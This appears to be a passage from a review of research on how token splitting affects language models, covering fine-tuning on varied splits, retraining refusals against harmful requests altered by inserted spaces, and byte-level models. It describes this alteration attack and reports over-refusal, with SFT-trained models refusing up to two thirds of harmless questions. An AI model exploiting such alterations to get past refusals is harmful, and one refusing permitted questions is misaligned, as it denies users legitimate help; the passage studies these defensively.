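They varied both the splits and the number of copies of each question. The most successful scheme used 30 copies of each question. In every group of ten, one copy was split canonically, one was split into single characters, and eight had intermediate splits, with lengths spread evenly from the canonical length to three times that length. A control used 30 copies of each question, all split canonically.

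| Training | Canonical | Random splits | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| 1 canonical copy | 79.2 | 72.3 | 66.3 |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |

Training on English alone improved the average across languages, and Ghosh and Jyothi report gains in every language. But most of the benefit came from repeating the questions rather than varying their splits. Training on varied splits gained 3.0 points on random splits, and repeating the questions with their canonical splits gained 1.9. Ghosh and Jyothi attribute the improvement from one canonical copy to ten to seeing several tokenizations, but the ten copies are identical. The improvement probably came from training for ten times as many steps.

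The model also did not become less sensitive to splits. It lost 8.5% of its score on random splits before training and 8.6% afterwards, because its canonical score rose as well. The control trained on canonical splits lost 9.4%, so the varied copies did preserve robustness that ordinary fine-tuning would have reduced. The paper calls the method an effective mitigation, which is too generous for an absolute gain of about one point.

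These results differ greatly from those on the word puzzles. Steger and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high, so each training step changed the model more, and their model had much more lost performance to regain. Their test was also entirely in English, which kept it closer to the training data than a test in a language such as Tamil could be. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered.

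### Retraining a model to refuse

If models answer some broken-up requests because safety training never included such text, then adding it to the training should restore the refusals. Li and colleagues tested this with 55 trained versions of models from five families, comparing two common training methods.

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the example answers to harmful requests were refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a pair is

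−log σ( β · (G − B) ),

where G is how much the log probability of the preferred answer has risen since training began, B is the same for the rejected one, β is a fixed strength, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. In this study the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer that the model itself had given to an altered request. Li and colleagues expected this contrast to make DPO more selective.

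In the main comparison, half of the training examples were ordinary helpful ones, and half of the harmful requests were altered in the same ways as in the test. SFT and DPO used the same training setting. The table shows the percentage of 200 harmful requests that got a harmful or partly harmful answer in at least one of many altered versions, and the percentage of 250 harmless questions that the model refused.

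| Model | Harmful answers: before | SFT | DPO | Harmless refused: before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 6.0 | 35.5 | 7.2 | 66.8 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 11.2 | 30.4 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0 | 1.5 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 66.8 | 5.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 4.4 | 32.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 8.0 |

Li and colleagues report that SFT closed the gap in three of the five families, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. This is hard to accept for Mistral, because its drop was only 4.5 points and they warn against reading much into differences below 10. Llama and Gemma improved greatly, but they also refused two thirds of the harmless questions. When Llama was trained on 200 examples instead of 1,000, its rate of harmful answers fell only to 29.5%, but it refused just 8.4% of the harmless questions.

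### Telling repair from blanket refusal

A test with only harmful requests can't show whether a model has started refusing everything, so Li and colleagues propose testing harmless questions too. A program inserts spaces into harmful requests, and into harmless questions that the model leans towards refusing, to try to turn the refusal gap negative. If training has repaired only the recognition of harmful requests, those requests should become harder to flip, while the harmless questions should stay as easy to flip as before. If both become harder to flip, the model has simply become more inclined to refuse.

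| Model | Harmful flipped: before | After SFT | Harmless flipped: before | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 10.0% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 22.0% | 95.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.8% | 36.0% | 76.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7% | 55.1% | 63.6% | 66.7% |

Llama, Mistral and Gemma show blanket refusal, and Qwen-2.5 shows a weaker form of it. Only Qwen3's results look like selective repair, and the evidence for that is weak. The 95% interval for its change on harmless questions runs from −23 to +31 points, and it gave almost as many harmful answers as before.

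The test starts from 50 harmless questions but counts only those that the model leans towards refusing, which may be a few before training and nearly all afterwards. A model's two percentages can therefore be based on different questions, which makes them harder to compare. Still, for the models that changed most, the ordinary refusal rates in the earlier table moved in the same direction.

Li and colleagues conclude that the missing examples are necessary for the repair but not sufficient, though a control experiment casts doubt on whether they are necessary. When Llama was trained on 1,000 examples without any altered text, it refused 67.6% of harmless questions, compared with 66.8% when the data included altered text. Flips of harmful requests fell by 49 points without altered text and 55 points with it. Most of the change in Llama therefore came from additional training in refusing, whether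 or not the text was altered.

Every altered request in the training data was harmful and was answered with a refusal, so training did little to teach the models to tell harmful altered requests from harmless ones. Adding harmless requests with the same alterations and good answers would penalize blanket refusal during training, and would be a fairer test of whether models can learn the distinction.

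DPO never produced blanket refusal, but it didn't reliably reduce harmful answers either. Only Mistral appeared to improve, with its harmful answers falling from 35% to 28%. Li and colleagues repeated that training four times with a smaller set of pairs, changing only the random seed between runs, and got 37%, 25%, 22% and 20%. The average is an improvement, but a developer who trained the model once might see none. More pairs didn't help Llama or Qwen-2.5, and higher learning rates didn't help Llama. The question is still open for Qwen3 and Gemma, because those models had given too few harmful answers to supply many pairs.

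All of these versions were trained using LoRA of rank 16, which makes a small correction to the model's weights. That may be enough to make refusals more common but not to connect them with words in unfamiliar pieces. Full fine-tuning, or safety training that includes such text from the start, could give different results. These experiments used only altered text, while Steger and colleagues trained on unusual splits of unchanged text but didn't test refusal. Neither study shows whether training on varied splits would restore refusals when only the tokens change.

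### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A model that reads single bytes has no alternative splits to learn, because it never merges bytes as BPE does. In the counting method of the first section, there is exactly one way to reach each position, so the probability of a text is a single product instead of a sum over tokenizations. A prompt also can't end inside a token, though it can end partway through a character that takes several bytes.

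Typing errors also change less of the input to a byte-level model. When someone types "youneg" for "young", the model still receives the same five letters in the same order, with an extra "e".

But the model still has to detect that the extra letter doesn't belong. Typos in Bengali cause large losses for Qwen3, even though its tokenizer already cuts Bengali nearly into single characters. This suggests that wrong letters could still do much harm, though limited training in Bengali may account for part of those losses. Look-alike letters remain a problem, since their bytes also differ.

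The main drawback of reading bytes is that sequences get longer. If English text averages 4.8 characters per token, as in the earlier example with GPT-4o's tokenizer, a byte-level model has 4.8 times as many positions to process. Ordinary attention compares every pair of positions, so it makes about 23 times as many comparisons. Some designs shorten the sequence inside the network. Charformer, for example, learns to group characters into larger units. A typo could then change the grouping and bring back some of the fragmentation.

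Li and colleagues name Charformer and two similar models, ByT5 and CANINE, as designs that should avoid the problem they describe, but did not test any of them. Removing the tokenizer also doesn't add broken-up requests to the safety data, so a byte-level model might recover a damaged word more easily than today's models and still not have learned to refuse the request that contains it.
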